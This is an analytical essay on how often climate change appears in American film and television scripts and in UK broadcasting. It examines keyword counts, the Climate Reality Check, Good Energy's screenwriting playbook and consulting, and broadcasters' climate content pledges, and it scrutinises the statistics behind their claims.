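Marketplace says the second count, *The Evolution of Climate On-Screen*, covers 2020 to 2024, while tvxs.gr says 2021 to 2024, which fits better because the first count already included 2020. The share of scripts with a climate term rose from 2.8% to 3.2%. Marketplace calls this a 14% increase, but it is only 0.4 percentage points. Across 35,120 scripts, that is about 140 more scripts with a climate term than the old rate would have produced, or about 35 a year.

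Although the difference is small, it is unlikely to be due to chance if the scripts are independent of one another. Chance would then produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise would run from about 0.2 to 0.7 points.

But scripts from the same series are not independent, because they share writers, characters and a setting. *Madam Secretary* had 94 of the 1,772 mentions in the first count, spread over 20 episodes. The science fiction series *Mars* had 44 in seven episodes, *The Politician* had 52 and *BoJack Horseman* had 43. Together, these four series supplied 13% of all mentions. Clustered observations like these contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so statisticians divide the sample size by a number called the design effect. If the design effect here were above about 2.7, the interval for the rise would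 include zero.

A design effect of 2.7 is plausible. If the typical series had 20 episodes in the database, the rate of climate mentions would only need to differ between series by about 5 percentage points to produce it. Even whole networks differed more than that in the first count, from 0.6% of episodes on The CW to 7.5% on CBS. So the rise may only reflect which series happened to be on the air. Seven new series with as many climate episodes as *Madam Secretary* would account for all of it. The researchers could settle the question by publishing results for each series.

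The database contains nearly everything, so in a sense the rise in the share is not due to chance. But it may not mean that writers in general have changed their habits, as campaigners hope, because a handful of unusual shows would produce the same 3.2%.

A change in the mix of channels could also have raised the share. If, for example, 60% of scripts came from traditional television, where 2% mentioned the climate, and 40% came from streaming services, where 4% did, the overall share would be 2.8%. If streaming's portion then rose to 60%, the overall share would be 3.2%, even if no writer changed anything. A similar shift has been happening. According to BroadwayWorld's *Women In Film and ReFrame Report Finds Women Remain Underrepresented*, the output of cinema films, broadcast television and cable declined between 2019 and 2025, while streaming television stayed roughly level. It is hard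 to say whether this shift raised or lowered the climate share, because CBS, a broadcaster, scored higher than any streaming service in the first count. Separate figures for each kind of channel would show the effect.

Cynthia Littleton, co-editor-in-chief of the trade magazine *Variety*, gave Marketplace another explanation for the increase, which she said matched "an enormous growth of overall production". More production would explain a larger number of climate scripts, but not a larger share of all scripts. She also thinks that climate change used to appear almost only in disaster films and that characters now come across it in daily life, as in the school comedy *Abbott Elementary*. If she is right, the way stories portray climate change may have changed more than how often they include it.

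Reusing the word list in a later search could hide part of a change. Giaccardi and colleagues left out "climate anxiety" because no character said it between 2016 and 2020. That didn't affect their count, but a second search with the old list would miss any later uses of the phrase. If the second search added new phrases, part of any rise could come from the longer list. Running both lists on both periods would avoid both problems.

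tvxs.gr also reports what the stories were about. Climate change and its causes appeared more often than before, but the scripts still dwelt on the consequences and on what individuals can do, and much less on large-scale solutions. Whatever the reason for the rise, and whether or not outreach had any part in it, 3.2% is a long way from Joyner's target of half of all scripts by 2030.

### A test for one film at a time

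The Climate Reality Check relies on people instead of a search engine to judge whether climate change exists in a story and whether a character knows about it. According to the test's website, Good Energy arrived at these two questions after interviewing more than 200 writers, showrunners, executives and communications experts. An unprecedented heat wave or a news item about rising seas can show that climate change exists in the story. A character can show awareness of it through dialogue, narration or behaviour, or by reading an article about the climate.

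In the summer of 2023, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and his team watched 250 of the decade's most-rated films for a study, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Is the Backdrop to Our Lives*. They excluded high fantasy, stories set on other planets, and anything set before 2006 or after 2100. Climate change existed in 32 of the films (12.8%), and a character knew about it in 24 of those (9.6% of the full sample). It came up in two or more scenes in only nine films.

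This pass rate is more than three times the word search's 2.8%, but the two figures do not contradict each other. The word search's total included every Tudor drama and fairy tale, whose characters could not plausibly discuss carbon emissions. It also covered obscure titles, while the film study looked only at popular ones.

The two methods also count different things. *Barbie* passed the test because a teenager accuses Barbie of killing the planet by glorifying consumerism. A *Mission: Impossible* film passed because of a speech about a coming war over a "rapidly shrinking ecosystem". Neither line contains any of the 36 keywords. In *Happy Death Day*, a student relives the day of her murder and keeps meeting an activist who asks passers-by to help stop global warming. The film counts once under the test, but a word search would record up to six mentions.

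Human coders can disregard irrelevant words, but they have to decide borderline cases. *The Wild Robot* passed even though nobody in it mentions climate change aloud. The film shows whales swimming over the Golden Gate Bridge, and its robot puts down a holiday brochure that advertises Florida as having more shoreline than ever. *Sirāt*, set in a drought-ravaged desert, did not fully pass because no character explicitly shows awareness of global warming. Another pair of coders might reasonably have decided either case differently. Two researchers coded each Oscar nominee in 2024, which reduces careless errors, but both would still have to interpret the rule.

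The film study shows the clearest trend in any of these counts. Seven of its 125 films from 2013 to 2017 passed, compared with 17 of the 125 from 2018 to 2022. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the change is very uncertain. Almost all of these films came out before Good Energy published its playbook.

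### Three years of Oscar nominees

Good Energy also applies the test each year to the films nominated for Academy Awards, which brings it publicity when the press is already covering films. Fictional features are eligible if they are set on Earth in the present or near future. In 2024, three of the 13 eligible nominees passed. In 2025 only one of ten did, which the organisers called a downturn.

Climate-Colored Goggles' *Climate change goes to the Oscars* (2026) reports that five of the 2026 nominees acknowledged climate change, a record. The five include *Sirāt*, which does not pass under the test's rules, so four films passed: *Arco*, *Bugonia*, *Jurassic World Rebirth* and *The Lost Bus*. The count was also only in its third year, when a record is easy to set. Joyner said she expected the upward trend to continue.

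With so few films, it is hard to tell whether there is a trend. The 2025 count of one pass in ten is exact because the list of nominees is complete, but an estimate of how common climate change is in prestigious films has to allow for luck in which ten were nominated. One pass in ten is compatible with an underlying rate between 2% and 40%, and three in 13 with a rate between 8% and 50%. If 16 films were eligible in 2026, five passes would be compatible with a rate between 14% and 56%, and four passes with a rate between 10% and 50%. These ranges overlap heavily, and a steady rate of about 20% would explain all three years.

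Good Energy hoped in 2024 that half of the eligible nominees would pass by 2027. A single film can move the result by 10 percentage points, so one unusual year could be enough to meet that goal or to make a successful campaign look like a failure. A five-year average would be a fairer test, but it would not generate news coverage every March.

### The claim that climate films earn more

The most attractive finding for a studio concerns box-office earnings. Of the 250 popular films, 220 had a cinema release. Among these, the 20 that passed both parts of the test earned $429 million on average, against $390 million for the 194 in which climate change did not exist. This difference is the source of the claim that films with a climate-aware character do 10% better at the box office. *Why climate change rarely makes it into the movies* (2026), an article in the student newspaper *The Miami Hurricane*,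 goes further and says that audiences are "rewarding" climate stories.

Twenty films are far too few for that conclusion. The website gives the averages without their standard deviations, but for a $39 million gap to stand out from chance, the standard deviation would have to be under about $85 million. *Happy Death Day*, one of the films that passed, earned $125 million, about $300 million below its group's average. A film that far from the average would be extremely unusual if the standard deviation were only $85 million. The real figure must be several times larger, because popular films range from modest horror films to blockbusters that earn more than a billion dollars.

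A single blockbuster could account for the whole gap. If one of the 20 films had earned $1.17 billion, the other 19 would average $390 million, the same as the films without climate change.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that most references to climate change came from science fiction and disaster films, as The Miami Hurricane notes. Such films tend to have large budgets, wide releases and often a famous franchise behind them, all of which bring in money whether or not anyone mentions the climate. A fair comparison would match each climate film with another of the same genre, budget and year. Calling a film "profitable", as the website does, also requires knowing what it cost as well as what it grossed. *Happy Death Day* cost $4.8 million and was surely a better investment than many films that took in three times as much.

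The sample is also poorly suited to reassuring an executive who worries that mentioning climate change will hurt a film. The researchers chose films that were already popular, so a climate film that flopped had little chance of being included. Twenty of the films mentioned climate change and did well, which rebuts the idea that a mention ruins a film, but the data don't show that adding one will sell more tickets.

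Giaccardi and colleagues had made a similar argument with bigger numbers. They counted more than 1.2 billion viewings of episodes with a climate keyword and $8.6 billion in earnings for 100 cinema films with one, and took this as evidence that such content does not alienate audiences. But they did not compare these totals with anything. The films averaged $86 million each, and without the same figure for other films, we cannot tell whether that is good or bad. The most-watched mention was a joke on *The Big Bang Theory*, in which Raj sponsors the penguins at the zoo out of guilt about his car. The episode drew 16.4 million viewers, but they had tuned in for the show rather than the climate reference.

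### How much climate change would be enough

A count shows how often a subject comes up, but calling it under-represented requires an idea of how often it should come up. Some critics reject the claim that climate change is under-represented. Shiny Herd's *Hollywood Thinks You Need More Movies About Climate Change* points to the 20 episodes of *Madam Secretary* and a string of other shows and films, and finds Hollywood already very interested in the subject. The viewing figures partly support this, since they include some of the most popular series on American television. Still, 1.2 billion viewings over five years is only about four for each American, and many of those viewings included just a single line about climate change.

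Giaccardi and colleagues found that characters said "dog" almost 13 times as often as all the climate keywords combined. This comparison proves little, because dogs live in people's homes and writers need them for ordinary scenes. News coverage is a better yardstick. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that 2.4% of American online news pieces contained the phrase "climate change" in 2021. The same phrase appeared in under 0.6% of scripts from the preceding five years, even though scripts are usually much longer than news articles. By this standard, fiction lagged well behind the news. The gap may have narrowed since then because news coverage declined, with the phrase appearing in 1.3% of pieces in 2025.

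The 28,000 mentions in unscripted television suggest that viewers who hear nothing about sustainability in a drama may hear about it in a programme on kitchens. British campaigners count mentions in both scripted and unscripted programmes. albert's *Your guide to creating world-changing content* describes a series of reports, issued since 2019, based on searches of subtitles from the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5, UKTV and Sky, which the accountancy firm Deloitte helps to analyse. Broadcasters already produce subtitles for viewers who are deaf or hard of hearing, so there is no need to build a database of transcripts. A repeated count also makes a trend easier to see than two American measurements several years apart. But a subtitle search has the same difficulties with ambiguous words, and a total that includes the news can rise because of one summit or heatwave, without any change in drama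 or comedy.

None of these methods measures the quality of the climate material. Heatmap News complains that the protagonists of climate television are often mouthpieces for big ideas, yet all of them would count as successes. A keyword search would also count a character who calls global warming a hoax. The number also becomes less informative once people try to raise it. A writer can pass the Climate Reality Check by giving a character a newspaper with the right headline, and a broadcaster could reach a target with one perfunctory line per episode. Viewers may notice such lines and resent them, and the story would then lose its main advantage over an advertisement.

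Good Energy responds that brief references have value of their own. According to the website, the test does not require any story to centre on climate change. Joyner argues that people who worry about climate change feel less alone when characters share the worry, and she told Grist that it is "a climate solution to see yourself on screen". Counting scripts cannot test this claim about the effect on viewers. If the aim is stories in which climate change matters to somebody, the film study includes a stricter measure, the share of films that mention it in two or more scenes, which was 3.6% over those ten years.

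## Good Energy's playbook and its consulting for writers

Good Energy wrote its *Climate Playbook* for screenwriters who have learned that 2.8% of scripts mention climate change and still have to work out what a character might say about it. It also offers consulting on particular scripts. The playbook is free online, so anyone can judge it, but the consulting is private, and outsiders have to rely mostly on Good Energy's own account of it.

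### What writers said held them back

Joyner began by interviewing writers, directors, producers and executives. According to Good Energy's *Story of Us*, they were eager to deal with the climate crisis but afraid of alienating or boring their audiences. Sustainable Brands reports that they also feared a backlash if the science was not completely accurate. Joyner told Elber that a big hurdle was that writers heard "climate story" and thought of the end of the world. The main purpose of the playbook was to show them other possibilities.

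The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with its own programme for screenwriters, spent months on similar conversations and heard much the same. People in the industry called the subject complicated, depressing, dry, preachy and divisive. They also worried that carmakers and oil companies might not buy advertising time in a show that attacks their products.

The list is more credible because two organisations heard the same complaints. But people who agree to talk to a climate group are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and a writer who finds it dull may prefer to blame the audience. The fears also need different remedies. A scientist can correct errors, and good examples can show that climate stories need not be about apocalypse, but neither will reassure a nervous executive.

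### Raising the money and writing the guide

Joyner explained on August's screenwriting podcast (*Scriptnotes, Episode 547*, 2022) how she financed the project. In the spring of 2019 she went to the Sierra Club, where people already knew her. With its support, she ran a pilot of two events and many conversations with writers, then used the results to show larger funders that writers wanted help. Bloomberg Philanthropies came next, and its staff wanted evidence that the effect could be measured, which helps explain why Good Energy has put so much effort into counting scripts. Joyner also credited a handsome pitch deck and her contacts from years of climate work, which a newcomer to the field would not have.

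The writing took about a year. Joyner worked with two television writers, Carmiel Banasky and Rae Binstock, in one large shared document to which guest authors contributed. The climate scientist Kate Marvel wrote the science section, and the Writers Guild of America East helped the team think about what guild members would use. At first the team had only enough money for a PDF. A few months in, conversations with writers convinced the team that a website would be easier to use, and the Walton Family Foundation paid for the website and for research. Good Energy also hired a consultancy to support the research and plan the distribution. YEA! Impact's *Good Energy Playbook* describes this work.

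Joyner says the team talked to more than 100 film and television writers. The launch statement from Bloomberg Philanthropies includes producers and other creative people in that count, so the number of writers may be lower. The statement names seven supporters: Bloomberg, the Walton Family Foundation, the Sierra Club, 1 Earth Fund, the Kenneth Rainin Foundation, the Center for Cultural Power and the CAA Foundation, which belongs to one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies. It does not give the size of any grant. Joyner told August that Doc Society, a film charity, was another big funder, and the Redford Center's *Good Energy Playbook* lists the Redford Center among the supporters and contributors.

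Good Energy's playbook had precedents, although Bloomberg Philanthropies called it "first-of-its-kind". The energy research organisation RMI (2018) had already written *Lights Camera Action*, a producers' guide to clean energy on screen. In it, RMI complained that negative portrayals of environmentally conscious characters made clean energy unappealing. The guide covered characters' jobs and identities, dramatic situations and plots as well as props. RMI acknowledges that it drew on earlier work by the Environmental Media Association and Hollywood, Health & Society. Good Energy's playbook is broader, because it covers the whole of climate change and the psychology of people living through it.

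### What the playbook contains

Good Energy's *What You'll Get Out of This Playbook* addresses everyone from a writer outlining a pilot to an assistant on the twenty-third season of a hospital drama. Most of them will not read all of a long website, so the natural place to start is the cheat sheet, *Weaving In Climate Change*, which has 16 short pieces of advice.

Much of the playbook's advice is about craft. It advises writers to start from a character they already have and choose the part of the crisis that they care about, such as a neighbourhood beside a refinery or the end of downhill skiing, and to avoid stock figures like the climate nag and the naive environmentalist. Under the heading "No shame", Good Energy reassures writers that they can write about climate change even if they fly and use plastic. Other parts are closer to a sales pitch. Good Energy claims that portraying climate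 change "can only" make a story more timely and relatable, and cites the success of *Don't Look Up*. That film was about a comet and starred Leonardo DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence, so its success is weak evidence of how viewers would receive a climate plot in a hospital drama.

The cheat sheet refers to a spectrum of four ways to include climate change, which Good Energy's *Climate for Every Story* explains with these examples:

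| Step | What goes into the story | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Climate-friendly objects or habits that the characters may never discuss | In *A Quiet Place*, people use solar panels because the silence keeps aliens away |
| Mention | A passing remark | In *Dead to Me*, a woman faints on seeing a man she thought she had killed, and blames climate anxiety |
| World | Climate events that affect the characters without driving the plot | In *Years and Years*, a family lives through storms and the end of bananas |
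| Character | People whose aims and problems come mainly from climate change | In *Woman at War*, a middle-aged woman tries to take down fossil fuel infrastructure |

The first step is the easiest for a production to take, but it leaves no trace in the script counts.

For placements, Good Energy's *Modeling Climate Solutions On-Screen* lists things that characters might do. It opens by conceding that reusable straws will not solve the problem and that society needs new laws and institutions. Yet ten of its thirteen kinds of action concern what people eat, wear, drive or do at home. The other three are talking about climate change, protesting and voting. Writers who follow the list will therefore mostly add more of the individual choices that scripts already show, and few of the large-scale solutions that scripts lack.

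Good Energy also advises writers to connect an action explicitly with climate change, which it says scripts rarely do.

One piece of advice is hard to reconcile with the promise of honest storytelling. If a scene needs a stranded car, Good Energy suggests a petrol car that has run out of fuel instead of an electric car with a flat battery, to avoid reinforcing people's fears. Either breakdown can happen, so an adviser who asks writers to show only one is doing publicity, and a writer may reasonably object.

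The chapters on character are more useful to a dramatist. They cover how people feel about climate change, including grief, anger and denial, and how those feelings might change what they do. Joyner told August that she likes stories in which characters work through such emotions and find courage, which she considers a better aim than hope. Good Energy's *Climate Heroes Ain't Saints* offers flawed people as models, including kleptomaniac student activists and somebody who steals a neighbour's solar power to charge a toothbrush.

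"Maria's Two Worlds," meant for stories about the future, follows one girl through two versions of her life, one in which society acts late but drastically and one in which it carries on much as before. According to TheWrap's *Why Screenwriters Should Keep Climate Change Top of Mind in Their Scripts*, a NASA scientist devised it with a story consultant who worked on the Marvel films. The device suits writers because keeping the same person in both worlds makes the difference between them easy to feel. Other chapters collect odd but real effects of warming, such as scorpion attacks and snow that algae have turned red.

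The playbook also contains sample premises. Good Energy's *An open-source digital guide to portraying climate change* includes one by Elijah Aron, a *BoJack Horseman* writer, in which BoJack goes to his school reunion and learns that the monarch butterflies from his drama club have all died. A "story seed" in Good Energy's *Climate Solutions* is stronger as drama because both families in it want something good, so the writer doesn't have to rely on a hero and a lecture. One boy's grandmother is raising money to buy a forest and return it to her tribe, but his best friend's father wants to build homes there for people on low incomes.

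Finally, the cheat sheet points writers to a library of experts they can consult, and Good Energy offers to make introductions. Talking to an expert eases the fear of making mistakes more than a written guide can, because the writer can ask about the specific events in a scene.

### The villain's backstory

At the launch, Good Energy (2022) advertised a chapter on the villain of the climate story as one of its main resources. In that chapter, *The Villain's Backstory*, the journalist Amy Westervelt tells the history of fossil fuel publicity from the late 1800s onward. Standard Oil commissioned *Louisiana Story*, a film that romanticised drilling and was nominated for an Academy Award. In 1998, after governments had agreed on the Kyoto climate treaty, oil company representatives and conservative groups met to draft a plan for persuading the public that the science was uncertain. Details like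 these give writers scenes and motives they can use to make the villain more than a greedy stock character.

Two related chapters go further. Good Energy's *Greenhouse Gaslighting* catalogues the industry's tactics so that writers can recognise and subvert them. Good Energy's *Revision and (Re)Structure* proposes that polluters become standard villains, as Nazis have been for decades, and recommends "Defund the Police" as the kind of radical narrative the world needs. An executive who already suspects that climate stories are left-wing propaganda would find support for that view here.

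The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that often criticises the environmental movement, objects to the whole approach. Its *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* attributes the story of conspiratorial corporations to the political outlook of Western progressive environmentalists. The history Westervelt describes is real, but it does not by itself explain why billions of people use oil, and a plot that ends by exposing one executive can leave viewers thinking that nothing else has to change.

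The writing also risks relying on stock characters. The screenwriter Leigh Medeiros, who has consulted with Good Energy on a campaign, lists antagonists in *Who Needs Bad Guys When You Have Climate Villains?*. One is the "petro-male", who blows soot at electric cars and insults women on his podcast. He is as much a stereotype as the climate nag, but he caricatures opponents of climate action instead of its supporters.

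The table of contents in a 2025 copy of Good Energy's playbook does not list *Greenhouse Gaslighting*, *Revision and (Re)Structure* or the villain chapter. The library of experts is also missing, which suggests that ordinary editing may explain the omissions just as well as political caution.

### One kitchen scene in four versions

An invented scene shows how the spectrum works. In a family drama set in the hills above Sacramento, Ruth is frying eggs when her daughter Nell announces she has taken a job in Phoenix. Ruth says she is happy for her, and burns the eggs.

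Joyner suggested to TheWrap that writers start by asking what climate change is doing to the story's setting, what that place will be like in ten years, and how the characters feel about it. For Ruth and Nell, the answers include extreme heat in Phoenix and wildfires at home.

- **Placement:** Ruth cooks on an induction hob, and through the window we see solar panels on the neighbour's roof. Every line stays the same.
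- **Mention:** Ruth objects that Phoenix is too hot to live in. Nell answers that with climate change their own town will be next. Ruth now has an argument to hide behind, so the line helps the scene.
- **World:** Ruth's insurer has cancelled the policy on the house because of the fire risk, and she was counting on Nell's wages to pay for a more expensive one. If Nell goes, Ruth may have to sell.
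- **Character:** Nell is leaving to campaign against the oil company that pays Ruth's pension. The series is now about climate change.

In any version, a writer using the cheat sheet would check that Nell isn't a nag. She might, for example, plan to fly home every other weekend, and Ruth might enjoy pointing out the emissions.

A production could make the first two changes a week before the shoot. Writers would have to plan the insurance problem into the season, because Ruth will still have it in later episodes. The last version would make it a different show. The insurance version probably helps both the drama and the subject most, since it raises the stakes of a decision that already matters to the audience. The induction hob is the only change that shows something viewers could copy, but nobody in the scene gives them a reason to, and most will be watching Ruth's face.

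### Mentions in every genre, or a few climate films

Good Energy's *What is a Climate Lens?* explains that the organization treats climate as a way of looking at any story, not as a separate genre.

The practical argument for this choice is strong. Quinn Emmett, a screenwriter who advised on the playbook, told August that even successful writers find it hard to get anything made. A line in a series already in production does not need a new commission. August added that the writer need not announce the intention, and the studio may not notice. The line also reaches people who would never choose to watch a climate drama.

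Another argument is that a remark by a character viewers like might correct their impression of how much other people care about climate change. Joyner told August that people underestimate how much those around them care. According to Good Energy, most Americans are at least somewhat concerned about global warming, but more than three in five rarely or never discuss it with family and friends.

The precedents that supporters mention are less helpful than they seem. August recalled that a tirade against merlot in the film *Sideways* cut sales of the wine, but that was a memorable speech about one product, and viewers could act on it by ordering something else. August and Joyner both pointed to smoking, which became rarer on screen and in life. Emmett himself noted that warning labels, lawsuits and restaurant bans also contributed. He cited research that people are most likely to install solar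 panels if their neighbours have them, but that research is about real houses on their own street, and solar panels on television may not have the same effect.

A casual mention can also work against its purpose. In the HBO Max comedy *Hacks*, which TheWrap cites as a good example, a young writer complains about "the planet ruined by climate change" while arguing about what her generation is entitled to. The joke makes climate change a normal topic, but it also implies that the damage is already done. The more casually characters mention a crisis, the more viewers may see it as something to grumble about and live with.

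The *Extrapolations* writer Dorothy Fortenberry described a different problem to Elber. Climate change is already affecting farmers in Bangladesh, Peru and Kentucky, but Hollywood seldom writes about them. She wanted stories about different kinds of people, and adding a line to an existing series about lawyers in Los Angeles does not achieve that.

Mentioning climate change seems a sensible thing to ask of a busy writer at first, but too little as a final goal. Good Energy also offers deeper steps, but its main target, for half of all scripts to mention climate change by 2030, counts a passing joke the same as a season-long plot.

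### How the consulting works

A writer or company normally starts the process by booking a free 15-minute call. Good Energy then defines the work and quotes a price. The first visit to a writers' room is also free. Good Energy takes on projects at any stage, from the first idea to the marketing of a finished show, and its staff includes working Hollywood writers and climate experts.

Its main product is an analysis of an existing project, preferably one that has nothing to do with climate change. The staff look for ways climate change could affect the characters' minds, the place where they live and their money. They also suggest how the community might respond and which solutions could appear. The client can receive this as a written brief, a brainstorming session or advice over a longer period. The insurance cancellation in Ruth and Nell's story is the kind of idea the analysis should produce.

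Clients pay for anything beyond the free introduction, though the service page doesn't list prices. Grants paid for the playbook and presumably also help pay for the free visits. It would be useful to know what share of income comes from fees, because a studio that pays for advice probably values it more than one that accepts a free talk.

Public sources give little detail about Good Energy's projects. Sustainable Brands lists Apple TV+, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, CBS, Showtime and Spotify as clients but names no series or film for any of them. Each could have bought a single workshop or a year of work. LMU's profile of the founder, *Anna Jane Joyner*, credits her with supporting several Oscar and Emmy winners but doesn't name them. The only series named in Good Energy's own history is *Madam Secretary*, and Joyner did that work before she founded the organisation. The films and series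 in the playbook's spectrum are examples its authors admired, and two of them, *A Quiet Place* and *Woman at War*, came out before Good Energy existed.

Advisers have good reasons to keep quiet about their consulting. Studios require secrecy about unreleased work, and NRDC's staff signed confidentiality agreements. Even after a release, writers may not like an advocacy group taking credit for their plot. A short public list could therefore reflect a lot of consulting or very little. A funder could ask for a confidential list that includes the length of each engagement and what the writers used.

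### Other people who advise writers

Hollywood, Health & Society has an easier job than Good Energy in one respect, because it mainly answers questions that writers already have. Its tip sheets summarise a subject in a form that suits a story, and its meetings let writers question an expert directly. It also publishes a total of the episodes it has influenced, which Good Energy does not do for its consulting. But Hollywood, Health & Society is a larger program that covers all of health, and a hospital drama needs expert help every week, whereas few series need a climate scientist to finish an episode.

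NRDC's programme, Rewrite the Future, launched publicly at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020. It began with panel discussions and then added private presentations for studios, which let staff advise on particular projects. They presented themselves only as climate experts and left the storytelling to the writers. NRDC also set up a fellowship with The Black List, a screenplay platform, for writers with their own climate scripts.

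Rewrite the Future sometimes seeks out a show, which Good Energy does not normally do. One funder wanted to reach centre-right Americans, so the staff used audience data to find popular series that those viewers watched. The staff knew a writer on one of these series and offered him free research. After interviewing seven NRDC specialists, they sent him a 4,500-word memo of real events that would suit the series. He was impressed and pitched one of the stories to his showrunner and producers. When NRDC described the case, he and its staff were arranging a presentation on climate storytelling for the show's other creative staff.

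NRDC also spent a year on a family film about a teenager who changes climate policy. Its staff commented on the outline and several drafts, introduced the producers to a more experienced partner, and helped them look for money. The film still had no financing when NRDC described the work. A running series already has an audience but has room for only a subplot or a line about climate change, while a new film can be entirely about it but may never get made.

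Narrower requests are easier to trace. Sheila Morovati's campaign *Lights, Camera, Plastic?* asks productions to replace disposable plastic on screen with reusable bottles and bags. Kutz reports in *From 'Hamnet' to 'Wicked'* that the 2026 Universal film *You, Me and Tuscany* used the campaign's guide, and that the studio has had its own sustainability programme since 2023. Green Production Guide's *Sustainability on Screen* (2023) has a similar checklist for settings, with solar roofs and wind farms for the present day, and solar windows and tidal power for the future. A set decorator can follow the checklist without consulting the writers. An outsider can also check whether a film did so, which is hardly possible with a conversation about a character's fears.

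### How screenwriters received it

August gave the fullest response of any working screenwriter. He wrote *Big Fish* and *Charlie's Angels*, and many professional writers follow his podcast. He had attended the launch and liked what he saw, especially the "no shame" advice and the inviting tone. The team chose that tone deliberately; Emmett said they wanted to tell Hollywood "We need you" without suggesting that writers were failing.

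August worried that *Don't Look Up* would become the model for climate films, and that audiences would not connect its comet with climate change. He thought smaller, more detailed work could achieve more. Joyner answered that the film's success had created opportunities, though she too wanted stories to depict climate change directly. August also asked how she would know whether the playbook had worked. She said Good Energy would keep measuring how often climate appears in scripts and would study what the stories were like. She did not mention any plan to find out who had used the playbook.

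This was a friendly conversation. Emmett had advised on the playbook and has known August for years, and nobody on the programme described trying the advice on a script. The trade press has been friendly too. Script Magazine's *How to Build a Climate Screenplay* recommends starting with an idea the writer already has, such as a romantic comedy in which a flood ruins a school's football pitch, because writers who begin with the issue often forget to entertain. In 2024 an article in Written By, the Writers Guild's magazine, took up the idea of a climate lens and praised *Abbott Elementary* for avoiding gloom. The idea has evidently reached writers who were open to it. A survey of Guild members, including those who ignored the playbook or gave up on it, would show how far the idea has spread beyond that group.

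Good Energy's supporters have sometimes claimed more. Bloomberg Philanthropies called the playbook "the industry's go-to guide" in the statement announcing its release, before the industry had had time to adopt it.

### The organisation in 2026

Good Energy was still active in 2026, when it applied the Climate Reality Check to that year's Oscar nominees. It also produced the second script count with USC, according to Marketplace. Joyner is chief executive. Other senior staff have included Banasky as vice president of editorial, according to Save the Redwoods League, and Bruno Olmedo Quiroga as vice president of strategy. Stories Sustain Us describes Olmedo Quiroga as a design researcher who had worked for the design company IDEO. Neither Good Energy's service page nor its history gives a budget or a number of completed projects, so a funder cannot use them to work out what a consultation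 costs or how many scripts a grant would reach.

The best-documented grants were for the 2022 playbook, and they do not show who funds the work now. NRDC's programme was also still running in 2026, when it was a partner of the Hollywood Climate Summit (2026) alongside Netflix and the CAA Foundation.

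## Climate pledges by broadcasters and video game companies

Even when a writer follows Good Energy's advice, an executive can still have the climate scene cut. Campaigners in Britain and Ireland therefore went to the companies that commission programmes, and the United Nations took a similar approach with video game makers. A company's pledge can influence hundreds of productions, provided that it commits the company to something and somebody checks whether the company has done it.

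Companies make two kinds of climate pledge, which their press releases tend to mix. Emissions pledges cover the fuel, electricity and travel used to make a programme or game, while content pledges cover what people see or play. A production can meet one kind without meeting the other. For example, a crime drama shot on renewable power may never mention the climate.

Emissions are easier to track than storylines, which have no unit comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide. The main UK broadcasters require productions to report their emissions, and BAFTA albert's *Accelerate 2025* (2025) gives a total of nearly 175,000 tonnes. BAFTA also describes a joint industry statement of intent to replace fossil fuel generators with clean temporary power by 2030.

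### The Climate Content Pledge

albert launched its content pledge on 3 November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. According to BAFTA albert's *Broadcasters and streamers sign up to the Climate Content Pledge* (2021), the 12 signatories accounted for over 70% of the time that UK audiences spent watching television and film. They included the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Sky and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, but not Netflix, Amazon or Disney. Twelve also overstates the number of separate decisions, because the BBC, BBC Studios and UKTV belong to one group.

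BAFTA albert's *What the pledge means to the industry* gives the full text of the pledge, which exempts news. The signatories promise to reach "more of our audiences" with content that helps people understand the path to net zero and make greener choices. (Net zero means cutting emissions and removing as much carbon from the air as is still emitted.) They will develop ways to consider climate themes when they commission and make programmes. They also promise to follow the science, represent visions of a sustainable future fairly, share research, work on better measurements and communicate regularly with colleagues, partners and audiences.

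The pledge sets no target for content and no baseline for "more". A commissioner who considers a climate theme and rejects it has still kept the pledge. This vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures, and it protects the editorial independence that broadcasters value. But it also makes it almost impossible to show that a signatory has broken the pledge.

### What the broadcasters report

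albert supports the signatories with training. By November 2022 it had trained more than 1,000 people and released a free editorial tool, according to BAFTA's *Broadcast industry’s climate change pledge drives increase in sustainable content* (2022). The signatories publish accounts of their progress, which they write themselves. In BAFTA albert's *Climate Content Pledge Update 2024* (2024), these accounts consist mostly of programmes that each company is proud of.

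Surprisingly, some of the examples come from reality shows rather than documentaries. *Married at First Sight UK* had a storyline about veganism, and a climate activist entered the *Big Brother* house, where she had to generate enough clean energy for the housemates' government to reach net zero. Other examples would probably have existed without a pledge. Warner Bros. Discovery lists *Salvage Hunters*, which is about buying and selling old objects and had been running for years. Channel 4 lists a new climate segment in its news programme, although the pledge excludes news.

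The claims about viewers rely mainly on survey answers. STV found that 72% were likely to make greener choices after seeing its Sustainable Scotland Week. UKTV found that 52% of viewers who had seen its food waste advertisement "had changed or were considering changing" their behaviour, which combines people who acted with people who might. Channel 4 has better evidence because it can count something people did. After *Joe Lycett vs Sewage*, more than 44,000 people wrote to their water company asking it to stop paying dividends until the sewers improved, though the programme was about polluted rivers and beaches rather than the climate.

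UKTV was also the first broadcaster to track climate references in its own commissions. In 2023/24, 61% of them contained a verbal reference and 67% a visual one, and UKTV set a target of 75% for each the following year. BAFTA albert (2024) later announced a common system for other broadcasters. From January 2025, they could use its forms to record a programme's genre, its climate themes and how prominent those themes are. The forms can also cover purely visual references, which albert's subtitle searches miss.

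BAFTA's *Why we must continue to act to ensure a greener screen industry* (2025) reports climate content in over 70% of productions in news and continuing drama (mainly soaps), and in 31% on average across all genres. These early results look high beside the American script counts, but the most common themes were food and agriculture, nature, waste and consumption, many of which would not match any of the American keywords.

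Counting productions rather than episodes may affect the figures as much as the choice of themes does. Suppose 3% of episodes mention the climate, roughly the American rate, and a production counts if any of its episodes does. If episodes were independent, a ten-episode series would have a 26% chance of counting, and a soap with 150 episodes a year would have a 99% chance. The British figures could therefore be this high even if British characters mentioned the climate no more often than American ones.

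albert publishes the tracking results without naming companies, so outsiders cannot tell which broadcaster is falling behind. Companies may report more honestly under this arrangement, but they also face less pressure to improve. A separate report on climate content was due in 2026, according to BAFTA albert (2025).

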